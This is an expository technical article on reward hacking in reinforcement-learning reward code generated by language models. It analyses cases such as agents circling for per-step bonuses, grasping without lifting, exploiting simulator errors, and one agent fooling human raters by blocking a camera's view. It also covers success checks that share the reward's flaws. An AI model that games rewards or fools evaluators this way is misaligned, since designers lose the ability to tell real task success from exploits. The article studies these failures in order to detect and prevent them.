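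The kettle task shows what changing the relative sizes can do. The human-written reward for it was

1 + u − R − L

where R is the sum of the distances from the right hand's five fingers to the kettle's handle, and L is the same sum for the left hand and the bucket's handle. The term u is the only one about pouring. It is 0 unless R and L are both below 0.7, and then it is 0.5 − 2D, where D is the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle.

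This formula can discourage the robot from getting its hands into position. If the spout is more than 0.25 from the bucket's handle, u is negative, so the reward drops once both hands are close enough to activate u. The robot could avoid the drop by keeping one hand slightly too far away. In the training run that Ma and colleagues print, R settled near 0.4 while L stayed around 0.85, above the threshold, and the robot almost never succeeded. These averages are consistent with the robot holding its left hand back, but also with it not having learned to reach the bucket with that hand.

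Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 this reward and the statistics from the run, and asked for an improvement. GPT-4 changed u to 1 − 2D, multiplied it by 5, and compressed the two distance terms. At the distances in that run, the old hand-distance terms subtracted about 1.3 per step, and the new ones would subtract about 0.3. The maximum contribution from u rose from 0.5 to 5. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. GPT-4 also raised the value of D at which u turns negative from 0.25 to 0.5, so the change in relative size may not explain all of the improvement.

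Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025) tested the relative size of reward terms by itself in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*. They started from a reward that a language model might write for pushing an object to a target. The reward is minus the object's distance from the target, plus a bonus b for touching the object. If the object is 0.3 from the target and b is 10, touching it without pushing gives 9.7 per step, and delivering it gives 10. If b is 1, the figures are 0.7 and 1. A robot that only touches the object therefore gets 97% of the available reward when b is 10 and 70% when b is 1.

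The experiment simplifies this to a point moving on a plane, with the object permanently attached so that the agent always receives the bonus. Across 10 random seeds, agents trained with b = 1 succeeded more often than agents trained with b = 10. Since no agent could gain or lose the bonus, none could have exploited it. The experiment shows that a large bonus makes the remaining differences in reward hard to learn from. In the training statistics, this failure to learn could look much like an exploit.

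Turcato and colleagues also warn that when the reward terms are unbalanced, agents may get stuck in states that earn reward but fall short of success. Their system, ARCHIE, adds a final reward for success that is at least ten times the total the agent could have collected on the way. This makes the test for success the most important part of the code, and GPT-4 writes that too. If the test were too easy to pass, the agent would get its largest reward for the wrong behaviour.

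### Grasping without lifting, and hovering

*Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model* (2023) includes a generated reward for grasping an object and lifting it off the floor. The reward subtracts the distance from the gripper to the object, adds 5 if the gripper touches the object, adds twice the object's height above 1 cm (in metres), and subtracts 10 for a collision. Lifting the object by 20 cm therefore adds only 0.4, and the robot would have to lift it by 2.5 metres to match the 5 it gets for touching it.

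Lifting still earns slightly more than touching, so a robot that never dropped anything should lift. A clumsier robot risks losing the contact bonus each time it tries. If a drop loses the bonus of 5 and a successful lift gains 0.4, trying is worthwhile only when the chance of a drop is below about 7%. The height term has a weakness similar to the Lego reward's, because it measures height at one point on the object. If that point is the centre, an object more than 2 cm tall already earns something while it rests on the floor, and standing a bottle upright would earn more than leaving it on its side. These points also come from reading the code. The paper's separate sparse reward avoids this problem by requiring the object to touch the gripper and not the floor.

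In CARD's experiments on Lift Cube, where a robot arm has to pick up a cube and raise it, one policy learned to grasp the cube and keep holding it without lifting it. The generated reward had terms for distance, grasping and lifting, plus a penalty on the arm's actions. After training, the grasp term was 77.25, the lifting term was 0 and the success rate was 0%.

This may not have been an exploit. The robot could have raised the cube without giving up the grasp reward, so a more skilled policy could have earned the rewards for both grasping and lifting. The robot may have been stuck at an intermediate stage, like Popov and colleagues' arm, which learned to grasp and went no further. Still, the robot kept receiving reward for as long as it held the cube, which makes an unfinished attempt look productive.

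CARD also compares the rewards of successful and failed episodes, and for Lift Cube the comparison exposed a worse problem. A failed episode had a higher return (−33) than a successful one (−170), even though it lasted almost twice as long (200 steps rather than 104). The language model responded by making the lifting term proportional to height and giving it a much larger weight, while leaving the grasp term unchanged.

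In the best-known case of a robot hovering near an object, the reward was learned from human judgements rather than written as code. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, people watched a simulated hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that they saw the scene from only one angle, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that the hand appeared to be holding the object.

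That trick would not work on reward code that measures distance in three dimensions, since the hand would still be some way in front of the object. But if the code rewards closeness and gives too little reward for grasping, a policy can collect reward by moving the hand next to the object and keeping it there.

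## Bonuses that can be collected again and again

In many tasks, success ends the episode and stops all further reward. If an agent can earn a bonus at every step until then, it may earn more in total by delaying success. A gripper that hovers beside an object is one example, but the clearest published case comes from a grid world.

### Walking in circles

In the 8×8 version of DoorKey, the circling agent earned 0.02 for every step forward and rarely reached the goal. Wang and colleagues call this failure "reward flooding", in which a bonus available at every step outweighs the reward for completing the task.

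DoorKey's own reward is small. According to Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, the benchmark's documentation page, an agent that reaches the goal receives

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

and the episode ends. An agent that runs out of time receives 0. *Teacher-student curriculum learning for reinforcement learning* (2022) gives the limit for the 8×8 version as 640 steps, and includes an example where the direct route takes 18 steps and earns 0.97.

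Wang and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. At that rate, 0.02 at every step forever is worth

0.02 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.99) = 2.0

The 640-step limit hardly changes the discounted total, since all the steps beyond it would add only about 0.003. Reaching the goal never earns more than 1. Without discounting, 640 forward steps earn 12.8.

These totals are upper limits, because an agent walking in circles also has to turn, and turning earns nothing. The table below allows for turns. It assumes that the bonus is added to DoorKey's own reward and that 12 of the 18 actions on the direct route are forward steps.

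| Behaviour | Return with γ = 0.99 | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|
| A forward step every time | 2.00 | 12.8 |
| Circling a 3×3 block (two steps, then a turn) | 1.34 | 8.5 |
| Circling a 2×2 block (one step, then a turn) | 1.00 | 6.4 |
| Going straight to the goal | 1.04 | 1.2 |

With discounting, the tightest circle is worth about as much as going straight to the goal, and a slightly wider one is worth more.

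The break-even point is easy to find. Suppose the agent stands next to a goal worth G and can earn a bonus b by waiting. Entering now earns G. Waiting one step and then entering earns b + γG. Waiting is therefore better whenever

b > (1 − γ) × G

If G stays the same, the agent faces the same choice at the next step, so it should never enter. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of more than 1% of the goal reward is enough to make staying out the better choice. With γ at 0.85, the lowest value Xie and colleagues used, the bonus would have to exceed 15%.

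This arithmetic shows that circling earns a high reward, but the agent may not have learned to prefer it to the goal. Agents trained without a generated reward seldom reached the goal either, so the circling agent may have reached it too rarely to learn how much reward it gives. One could test this by placing the trained agent next to the goal and seeing whether it enters.

In a milder case from Wang and colleagues, another generated reward for the same task gave 0.2 once for picking up the key, 0.25 once for opening the door, and 0.01 at every step while the agent held the key. The code appears to stop the per-step bonus when the door opens. Holding the key forever would be worth about 1.0, so an agent that had not yet learned to reach the goal would lose reward by opening the door for 0.25.

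The same function subtracted 0.02 per step during the last fifth of the episode, presumably to discourage stalling. Discounted to the first step at γ = 0.99, the whole penalty is less than 0.01. Even so, the agent reached the goal in 29% of episodes after a short training run, so the bonus did not always keep it from finishing.

### Hovering beside the goal

A positive proximity bonus can have the same effect. The proximity term in GPT-4's cabinet reward gives 0.5 per step at a distance of 5 cm. Suppose a task used this term and ended the episode on success. With γ at 0.99, hovering at 5 cm would be worth 50, so the reward for finishing would have to exceed this. With γ at 0.85, a finishing reward of 3.4 would be enough. Whether the same reward code is exploitable can therefore depend on the learning algorithm's settings.

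One remedy is to keep the episode running after success and keep rewarding the agent for staying in the successful state. Müller and Kudenko (2026) do this in the robot tasks of *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*. The robot receives a reward of 1 per step once the object is in place, and every episode runs to its full length, so the robot gets more reward by placing the object sooner.

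Another fix is to subtract the distance to the goal instead of rewarding closeness. The agent then loses reward on every step it spends away from the goal, so it has no reason to linger. But if a failure such as a crash also ends the episode, the agent may gain by failing quickly. With γ at 0.99, a robot stuck 40 cm from its target and losing 0.4 per step would lose a discounted total of 40, which is more than it would lose by crashing immediately for a penalty of 10.

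### A bicycle and a boat

Human-written rewards led to the same behaviour decades earlier. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. On each lap it earned reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

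OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, but none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

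### Payments that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known bugs in shaping to rewards that were not potential-based. Such a reward pays γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where the function Φ is called the potential. Over the first three steps, with later payments discounted as usual, the agent receives:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
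- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The first part of each line cancels the second part of the next. After T steps, only the two ends remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The total bonus depends only on the starting state, the final state and the number of steps T. If the agent returns to its starting state, the total is (γᵀ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is zero without discounting. With discounting, a single loop gains a little if Φ(s₀) is negative and loses a little if it is positive. But if the agent keeps going forever, the final state's contribution shrinks to zero and the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever route it takes.

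No potential could produce the DoorKey bonus, because an agent that takes four steps and four turns around a 2×2 block ends up on the same square, facing the same way, with 0.08 more reward. With a potential-based reward, the agent riding the bicycle would have lost on the return half of each lap the reward it gained on the first half.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also states a converse in its abstract. Any other change to the original reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy the best one in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

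### What happens when the episode ends

When an episode stops after T steps, the cancellation leaves the term γᵀΦ(s_T). This term depends on where and when the agent stopped, so it can change which policy is best. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero removes it.

In a toy world from *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, two moves forward end the episode, and the second gives a reward of 1. Staying at the start gives a reward of −0.1 per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, moving forward twice is worth 0.9, and staying forever is worth −1.

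If the potential is −5 in every state, including the final one, each step earns an extra 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. Staying forever is then worth 4 and moving forward only 0.5 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.85, so the agent should stay. If the final state's potential is zero instead, the last step earns an extra 5 rather than 0.5. Moving forward is then worth 5.9, which is 1.9 more than staying, the same margin as before shaping.

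The paper tests four potentials in this world, and the best policy stays the best under all of them. With a constant potential of 1, that policy's value is 0.71, which equals 0.9 − 1 + 0.81, so the final state kept its potential. The test still passed because keeping that potential did not change the best policy for any of the four potentials tested.

When terminal potentials are zero, every policy's shaped return equals its task return minus the same constant, the average potential of the starting state. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves this for undiscounted episodes of fixed length. Shaping therefore preserves the ranking of all policies, including the bad ones. This makes the shaped reward and the task reward what Skalse and colleagues call an unhackable pair, which is rare for agents that can act at random.

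*Length Value Model* (2026), which considers shaping for training language models, adds two conditions for the standard guarantee. The shaping must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential must stay fixed while the policy trains.

### Why generated rewards rarely have this form

Wang and colleagues state that their generated rewards don't have to take this form. The functions can contain terms such as penalties for standing still, and they don't include the discount correction. A potential-based term also needs both the old state and the new one, but the Eureka rewards compute their terms from the current state alone. γ is a setting of the learning algorithm, so a prompt that describes only the environment doesn't include it.

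Robotics engineers seldom use potential-based shaping either. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a simulated running humanoid, notes that most successes in robotics relied on simpler direct shaping. A language model that imitates published reward code will therefore have few examples of potential-based shaping to copy. In the study, the potential-based version learned only marginally faster, though it was less sensitive to how the reward terms were scaled.

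A bonus for progress comes close. Suppose the code pays Φ(s′) − Φ(s), the plain increase in closeness, and leaves out γ. The discounted total over an endless run then works out as

−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ) × (Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …)

This omission adds a bonus of (1 − γ)Φ for each state the agent enters. If γ is 0.99 and the potential rises to 1 beside the goal, the agent gets an extra 0.01 for each step it spends there. If the code also sets the goal's potential to zero, that bonus is just enough to make the agent indifferent between hovering beside the goal and collecting a goal reward of 1. Entering the goal then yields a total of 0, because the drop in potential cancels the goal reward, and hovering also yields 0. If the goal's potential stays at 1, entering yields the full 1 and the agent should go in.

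### Milestones that count once

A simpler repair is to reward each milestone only once per episode, which requires the reward function to keep a record of the milestones the agent has reached. The interface that Wang and colleagues provide includes a dictionary that lasts for the whole episode, so the code can store the fact that the agent has picked up the key and give no reward for picking it up again.

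The record matters whenever the agent can undo a milestone. If a function gave 0.2 for every pickup and the agent could drop the key, repeatedly picking it up and dropping it would earn a discounted return of about 10 with γ at 0.99. With the record, the key and door bonuses above add up to at most 0.45.

Wang and colleagues point out that milestones can still change which route is best. Suppose a function gives 0.2 for entering a room that the agent doesn't need to visit. With γ at 0.99 and a goal reward of 1, a delay of 22 steps reduces the value of the goal by about 0.2, so the agent gains from any shorter detour. The damage is limited because the agent still reaches the goal, but it takes a worse route than it would have without the bonus.

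A milestone also has to be defined by the right event. Rewarding Popov and colleagues' robot only once for getting the brick 3 cm off the table would have limited what it could earn by flipping the brick, but flipping would still have earned the bonus.

### What a potential cannot repair

Potential-based shaping preserves the original reward's ranking of policies, so if that ranking is wrong, the shaped reward's ranking is wrong too. Krakovna and colleagues, in their article for DeepMind (2020), describe the boat race's points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not potential-based. According to OpenAI, though, the game did not directly reward progress around the course. Replacing the points with a potential-based version would therefore have stopped the circling, but the agent would have had no reason to race unless someone also wrote a reward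 for finishing.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how quickly an agent learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is. A good potential therefore gives the agent useful initial estimates. If the potential is bad, the agent has to correct its estimates through experience, and it can still end up with a poor policy if training stops before it does.

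### Language models that supply the potential

Two recent systems compute the potential from a model's judgement of states. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, a language model breaks the task into subgoals and scores each state from 0 to 1 for progress towards the current subgoal. The potential is this score multiplied by a constant. The paper argues that wrong scores can slow learning but cannot change the best policy. It does not claim that the system learns faster than existing methods.

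However, the scores in the printed formula can fail to cancel when the subgoal changes. When the agent completes a subgoal, the formula adds the old subgoal's score on arrival, then subtracts the new subgoal's score on departure. Suppose the agent reaches the key, where "get the key" scores 1 and "open the door" scores 0. The agent gets a bonus for arriving, and nothing is subtracted when it leaves. The system also replans from time to time, and if a new plan repeated an old subgoal, the agent could collect the bonus again. Using the new subgoal's score for both arrival and departure would make them cancel again.

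Müller and Kudenko use a vision-language model to compare pairs of camera images and pick the one closer to the goal. A small network learns a potential from these choices, with terminal states fixed at zero and all other values below 0.9. Because the goal reward is 1, entering a goal that ends the episode would still earn a positive reward after the potential is subtracted. The system recalculates its stored rewards each time the potential changes during training. They cite an earlier proof that shaping can preserve the best policy even when the potential changes.

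They compared this with RL-VLM-F, an earlier method that uses the learned score directly as a reward, to which they added the task reward. The two methods did about equally well at opening a window and a microwave. On the other three tasks (pressing a button, turning a stove knob and flipping a light switch), the direct reward interfered with learning, and some policies settled on behaviour that was worse for the task. The potential-based version improved on the task reward alone in all five tasks.

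The vision-language model's choices were often wrong. For opening a drawer and a door, they were no better than chance, and the potential-based version did only slightly better than the task reward alone. In a separate test on the door task, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model with a program whose accuracy they could set. Even when every choice was wrong, the robot eventually learned the task, though it tended to learn more slowly at first than with no shaping.

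Neither system has the model write the potential as program code. A designer could ask a language model to write code for Φ alone and have a fixed, human-written function compute the difference, apply the discount and set the terminal value to zero. The model could still write a poor Φ, but it couldn't add a bonus for walking in circles.

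## Generated rewards that read variables hidden from the agent

Robot rewards take distances, drawer openings and the contacts that earn bonuses directly from the simulator, which has their exact values. A real robot has to estimate these quantities from cameras, joint sensors or touch, and it cannot measure some of them at all. A hidden simulator variable, or privileged variable, is a quantity whose exact value is available in the simulator but which the deployed agent cannot observe.

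### What the reward code can read

*Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapted Eureka to train a four-fingered robot hand to turn objects by touch. The paper reprints Eureka's rule that the variables in the reward code "must contain only attributes of the provided environment class definition". The rule is meant to stop the language model from inventing variables, but it does not limit the code to things a robot could sense.

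Eureka's prompt includes only the observation part of the environment's source code, but those observations are whatever the simulator computes for the simulated agent. In Text2Touch, the reward code can draw on more than 70 variables, including the object's exact position, orientation and spin, while the real hand has only joint sensors and touch-sensitive fingertips.

Some systems also give the language model information about success. *ANYTASK* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that invents robot tasks and generates training data for them. Its reward code can call functions that return an object's position, the state of a drawer's joint, or whether the gripper is holding something. The reward code cannot call the success check, but the prompt contains the check's code. Field and colleagues do the reverse by giving the reward code the value of a success bonus but leaving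 the conditions for earning it out of the prompt.

Heng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution*, help the language model choose variables by keeping a table of how often earlier rewards used each variable and how much success followed. If a reward with four variables achieves a success score of 0.8, each variable gets a credit of 0.2. The prompt then favours variables with high credit and little previous use. The table does not record whether a real robot could measure each variable.

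A reward can use hidden variables in four ways, with different risks:

| What the reward uses | Possible problem | Cases in the work discussed here |
|---|---|---|
| Exact state, during training only | None | Four tasks that worked on real robots |
| The same conditions as the success check | Reward and check accept the same wrong behaviour | One reported exploit |
| Contact flags or physics that the simulator gets wrong | The behaviour fails outside the simulator | One policy that failed on a real robot |
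| Quantities that the policy can neither sense nor infer | The behaviour works only on average | No demonstrated exploit |

### Exact state used only in training

The reward function has no role once training ends, so it can use information that the policy never receives.

In Text2Touch, Field and colleagues first use simulation to train a "teacher" policy that receives hidden variables such as the object's position and velocity. They then train a "student" to copy the teacher's actions using only joint and touch readings, and run the student on the real hand. Across ten household objects, students from three generated rewards averaged between 1.18 and 1.37 full rotations per trial, compared with 0.99 for a student from a human-written reward.

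*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2024) extended Eureka to real robots. It added safety instructions to the reward prompt and had GPT-4 choose how much to vary friction, mass and other physical properties during training. One generated reward trains a four-legged robot to run at 2 metres per second. It reads the robot's exact forward speed and torso height, neither of which the deployed policy receives as input. On a real track, the resulting policies averaged 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed setup.

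Another DrEureka reward trains the robot to balance on a yoga ball and reads the ball's exact position. The policy gets no measurement of the ball, yet the real robot stayed on it for an average of about 15 seconds in the laboratory. A fourth task, in which a robot hand rotates a cube, also worked on hardware. These policies can probably infer much of what they cannot measure, because they receive a history of joint readings, and a shifting ball or cube changes how the joints respond.

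### Rewards that copy the success check

AnyTask's language model writes the success check first. It then rewrites the task description to match the check, and uses the check's code as a guide when writing the reward. Gong and colleagues do this to keep the three consistent, but a mistake in the check can then spread to the description and the reward.

They print the reward for placing a softball on top of a clamp. At each step it adds:

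- 10,000 if the ball is less than 5 cm from the clamp horizontally and more than 3 cm above it;
- 100 if the simulator's grasp flag is on;
- two small terms for the ball's position, worth at most 1 each.

The success check applies the same two limits to the same two distances. Neither distance establishes that the ball is resting on the clamp, so the check would count a ball held in the air above the clamp as a success. A gripper that holds the ball there earns about 10,100 per step, and one that puts it down and lets go earns about 10,000. If the episode continues after success, the grasp bonus therefore rewards the robot for never letting go. A check that also required an open gripper, as another AnyTask check does, would reject the held ball.

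One of the small terms has another fault that comes from copying. It treats the 5 cm limit as a target, so it peaks when the ball is 5 cm off to the side and falls to about half that value when the ball is centred. This probably matters only before the robot first succeeds, because the bonus of 10,000 is so much larger.

Both prompts also include a worked example for picking up an apple, and the example's reward and check disagree. The check requires the robot to lift the apple by more than 40 cm, but the reward gives its 10,000 bonus above 30 cm. A robot that holds the apple at 35 cm would earn the full reward but fail the check, which would alert a designer to the fault. When the reward copies the check's limits, a fault in those limits produces no such disagreement.

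Gong and colleagues report one such exploit. In pick-and-place tasks, policies trained on generated rewards pushed objects instead of picking them up. AnyTask's checks use only the initial and final states, and an object can end up in the same place either way. For example, a check for placing marbles beside a skillet lid requires the marbles to be within 15 cm of the lid, at roughly the same height, and out of the gripper, so marbles pushed across the table would pass. The system keeps only successful episodes as data for teaching other policies to pick things up, so the pushing that Gong and colleagues found in that data must have passed its checks too.

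They don't say how many tasks or episodes this affected. They also didn't compare these rewards with ones written without access to the check, so the case doesn't show that the reward and the check share a flaw because the model copied the check. A language model that had never read the check might have written a reward with the same weakness, and selecting rewards by success rate would still have favoured pushing.

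Heng and colleagues keep the success code out of the reward writer's prompt. But they warn that a user's task description can conflict with an expert's success code, so they have a second language model read both and rewrite the description to agree with the code. A flaw in the success code can therefore still reach the reward through the rewritten description. The search also selects rewards by their score on the success code, as Eureka's search does with its task score.

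Sharing the success signal has a large benefit, though. In Text2Touch, the best reward from each of five language models multiplies the success bonus by a factor between 5 and 50. No policy exceeded 0.18 rotations per episode when the models could not scale the bonus, but the best policy for each model exceeded 5 when they could and the prompt also listed every variable.

The best reward from GPT-4o depends almost entirely on the success bonus. Its orientation term measures the length of the quaternion for the rotation between the object's current and target orientations. That length is always 1 for a rotation, so the term stays at about 0.015 whichever way the object points. Only the bonus rewards turning the object, so if the success condition had been unsound, nothing else would have rewarded the right orientation. The policy still learned to turn the object, and it turned real objects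 as well, which suggests that the condition was sound.

### Rewards that rely on simulator errors

The clearest failure comes from a DrEureka experiment on the running task. Ma and colleagues generated one reward with safety instructions and one without. They trained a policy on each without varying the simulator's physics, to isolate the effect of the instructions.

| Measure | With safety instructions | Without |
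|---|---|---|
| Speed in simulation (m/s) | 1.70 | 1.83 |
| Task score per step at that speed | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| Speed on the real robot (m/s) | 1.21 | 0 |

Without the instructions, the simulated robot ran with three feet and its hip dragging on the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line.

The task score in the second row is exp(−(v − 2)² / 0.25), where v is the forward speed in the simulator. Because the score depends only on speed, it is higher for the dragging gait than for the one that works. The reward written without safety instructions also has no term for the height of the torso. It is higher for speeds close to 2 metres per second and lower for abrupt actions and rotation of the body.

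The safety instructions specified a torso height near 0.34 metres, a level body and smooth leg movements. GPT-4 then wrote a reward that multiplies its terms together, so a torso 10 cm too low cuts the whole reward by 39%. A person had to supply these requirements because the simulated scores would not have shown that they were needed.

Whether the dragging gait was an exploit depends on how the task is stated, as with the squat-jumping humanoid. The prompt without safety instructions asked for a speed of 2 metres per second and did not mention a real robot, and by that standard the gait nearly succeeded. But it failed on hardware, where the researchers wanted it to work. Ma and colleagues describe the behaviour as exploiting the simulation but do not identify which part of the simulated physics made it possible. Policies also normally lose some speed when moved to hardware, as the policy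 with safety instructions shows.

DrEureka's cube task involves an error in a measurement. The simulator sometimes reports extreme values for the cube's angular speed, so Ma and colleagues told GPT-4 to aim for about 0.25 radians per second. The reward it wrote is

0.25 + (1 − exp(0.25 − ω))

when the measured speed ω exceeds 0.25, and ω otherwise. A false reading of 100 earns about 1.25, five times as much as the target speed. But a false reading of −100 loses 100, because the function has no lower limit. Unless the errors are nearly always positive, a policy would lose by provoking them. The human-written reward avoids the issue by limiting ω to the range from −0.25 to 0.25.

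A contact flag can also be on when there is no grasp. Text2Touch's simulator code counts a fingertip as touching the object if the object is in contact with something and the fingertip is pressing on something. The code does not test whether they are touching each other. If the object lay on the palm while two fingertips pressed together, the code could count two contacts with the object, and GPT-4o's reward function would add about 0.69 per step for them.

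Field and colleagues report no policy that did this, and their final policies probably did not depend on it, since they achieved successful rotations on the real hand. The simulator's contact errors may have made good policies look worse. In simulation, the three teachers whose students were tested on hardware lasted 23 to 24 seconds on average before the episode ended, compared with 27 for the teacher trained on the human-written reward. On the real hand, their students lasted 21 to 25 seconds, compared with 20 for the student from the human-written reward. Field and colleagues suggest that the simulator's rigid contacts give abrupt signals, whereas real touch sensors respond smoothly and let the hand correct a slip early.

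### Rewards for what the policy cannot perceive

In the DrEureka cube task, the policy receives 16 joint angles and a memory of earlier ones. The reward depends on the cube's spin, its sideways movement and whether it falls. If two situations produce the same joint readings, the policy has to treat them alike, even when the same action earns very different rewards in each.

Suppose a certain history of readings can mean either that the cube is secure or that it is slipping. Pushing with a finger earns 1 if the cube is secure. If it is slipping, the push makes it fall and loses 5, which is the fall penalty in the generated reward. Let p be the probability that the cube is secure. If waiting earns nothing, pushing is better on average when

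p − 5(1 − p) > 0

which means p must be above 5/6. With p at 0.9, the best available policy pushes every time and drops the cube in one case out of ten. An agent that could perceive the slip would wait in that case.

This is a limitation of the sensors more than an exploit, since the reward correctly penalizes every fall. It becomes a reward design problem if the penalty is too small to keep the risk of falls at a level the designers would accept. Leaving aside the reward lost after a fall, the penalty equals the maximum reward for 32 steps of spinning in the human-written cube reward, but for only 4 steps in the generated one.

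The real-robot results fit this difference but do not prove that it matters. Policies from the generated reward turned the cube by 4.7 radians on average and held it for 16.3 of 20 seconds, while the human-designed policy turned it by 3.2 radians and never dropped it. Both rewards read the cube's hidden state, so access to hidden variables cannot explain the gap. The two setups also varied the simulator's physics differently. The best of the 16 generated configurations turned the cube by 9.4 radians without dropping it.

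Copying a teacher creates a similar problem. Text2Touch trains the student to minimise the squared difference between its action and the teacher's. If the teacher moves a finger left in one situation and right in another, and the student cannot tell the situations apart, the student minimises its error by averaging the two actions, which may mean not moving the finger.

Students from the generated rewards lost about as much performance as the student from the human-written reward. They should have lost more if the generated rewards had encouraged their teachers to depend unusually heavily on hidden variables. In simulated tests with objects heavier than those used in training, students from the five generated rewards achieved 37% to 44% fewer rotations than their teachers had in the original tests. The student from the human-written reward achieved 40% fewer.

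In AnyTask, Gong and colleagues trained policies that receive 3D point clouds, the kind of data depth cameras produce, on episodes collected in different ways. In lifting tasks, policies succeeded 4.7% of the time when trained on episodes from the generated-reward agent and 42% of the time when trained on episodes from a scripted planner. The planner's scripts also read exact object positions, so hidden variables alone cannot account for the difference.

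### Whether reading hidden variables is reward hacking

The main argument against calling this reward hacking is that nobody deploys the reward. Human engineers also use hidden variables in their rewards, often more of them. The human-written reward for the Text2Touch hand uses 66 variables, while the best generated ones use 5 to 12. Exact measurements can even prevent exploits, such as the one in which a simulated hand only appeared on camera to be holding an object. The choice of inputs to the reward code is also not an exploit by itself, because an exploit is something an agent does.

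The counterargument is that the success check may share the reward's error. If a behaviour earns a high reward only because some simulator quantity is wrong, and the success check reads the same quantity, the behaviour passes and the designers see a high return and a high success rate. Running more episodes or random seeds in the same simulator would not help, because each test would repeat the error.

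The two arguments are compatible. Using a hidden variable in the reward is not hacking, but using it in both the reward and the test removes one way of detecting hacking. Whether hidden variables make exploits more common is still unsettled, since none of these papers compares policies trained on the same task with and without them in the reward. The problem with testing did occur in DrEureka, where the reward and the task score both used the robot's speed from the simulator. The researchers discovered the failure only when they put the robot on a five-metre track in their laboratory.

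## When the task score is also a poor measure of the task

A revision loop keeps the reward code whose policy gets the highest task score. But the task score is also a proxy, and a policy can raise it without doing the task. When that happens, the loop keeps the reward code responsible and prompts the language model to improve on it. Further rounds don't correct the mistake, because they use the same score. In DrEureka's running experiment, for example, the dragging gait got a higher task score than the one that worked on a real robot.

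### What Eureka's scores measure

Ma and colleagues print the score for each of their 29 tasks beside the task description. Twenty of the tasks use a pair of simulated hands, and most of their scores are simple thresholds, such as 1 if a distance is small enough and 0 otherwise. Several of these thresholds cover only part of the description:

| Task | What the description asks for | What the score requires | What might also pass |
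|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hold a kettle and a bucket, and pour water from one into the other | Spout within 0.05 of the bucket | Holding the kettle upright beside the bucket |
| BottleCap | Open a bottle without letting the cap fall | A distance, presumably from cap to bottle, above 0.03 | Dropping the cap |
| GraspAndPlace | Pick up an object and put it in a bucket | Object within 0.2 of the bucket | Leaving the object next to the bucket |

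The last column comes from reading the formulas, and Ma and colleagues do not report policies that behaved this way.

The simulator represents the kettle's water as small balls, but the score doesn't count them or check that the kettle tilts. GPT-4's revision of the kettle reward raised the success rate from 11% to 91%, which means that the spout came close to the bucket more often. The revised reward has no term for tilting or water either. The robot may have poured some water, but neither of the loop's two measurements would have detected it.

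A narrow score can also hide a faulty revision. In the throwing and catching task, a revision that mistakenly halved the weight on rotation still raised the success rate from 33% to 64%. The score measures only whether the object is within 0.03 of its goal position, so the reduced sensitivity to rotation did not lower it, and the new formula put slightly more weight on distance.

The four door tasks have a different problem. Their scores depend on a variable called `door_handle_dist`, apparently the gap between the handles of a double door. If a small gap means that the door is closed, three of the scores contradict their descriptions:

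| Task name | What the description asks for | Score is 1 when the door is | Score agrees with |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorCloseInward | Open a closed door | Closed | The name |
| DoorCloseOutward | Open a closed door | Closed | The name |
| DoorOpenInward | Close an open door | Open | The name |
| DoorOpenOutward | Close an open door | Closed | The description |

In the first three tasks, a policy that did what the description asks would score zero. If the descriptions were right about how the door starts, a robot could succeed at these tasks without moving. The descriptions are probably wrong, since the task names agree with the scores. Ma and colleagues used the official descriptions where they could, so the error may have come from the benchmark.

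GPT-4 saw both versions, because each description begins with the name of the task. If some of its 16 candidate rewards followed the name and others followed the rest of the text, the search would keep whichever kind scored higher, and the contradiction could go unnoticed. In three of the tasks, the search would discard the rewards that followed the instruction.

### A faster humanoid that viewers liked less

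Ma and colleagues also tested whether people's preferences matched one of the scores, the forward progress of the running humanoid. They ran a second version of the loop in which a person's comments on the gait replaced the training statistics, and GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16. They then showed 20 students a video of a policy from each version, in random order, and asked which they preferred.

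| How the reward was developed | Forward speed | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by task score | 7.53 | 5 of 20 |
| Revised from human comments | 5.58 | 15 of 20 |

The policy that most viewers preferred was 26% slower, so a loop that selected for speed would have rejected it. Ma and colleagues interpret the result as trading speed for stability.

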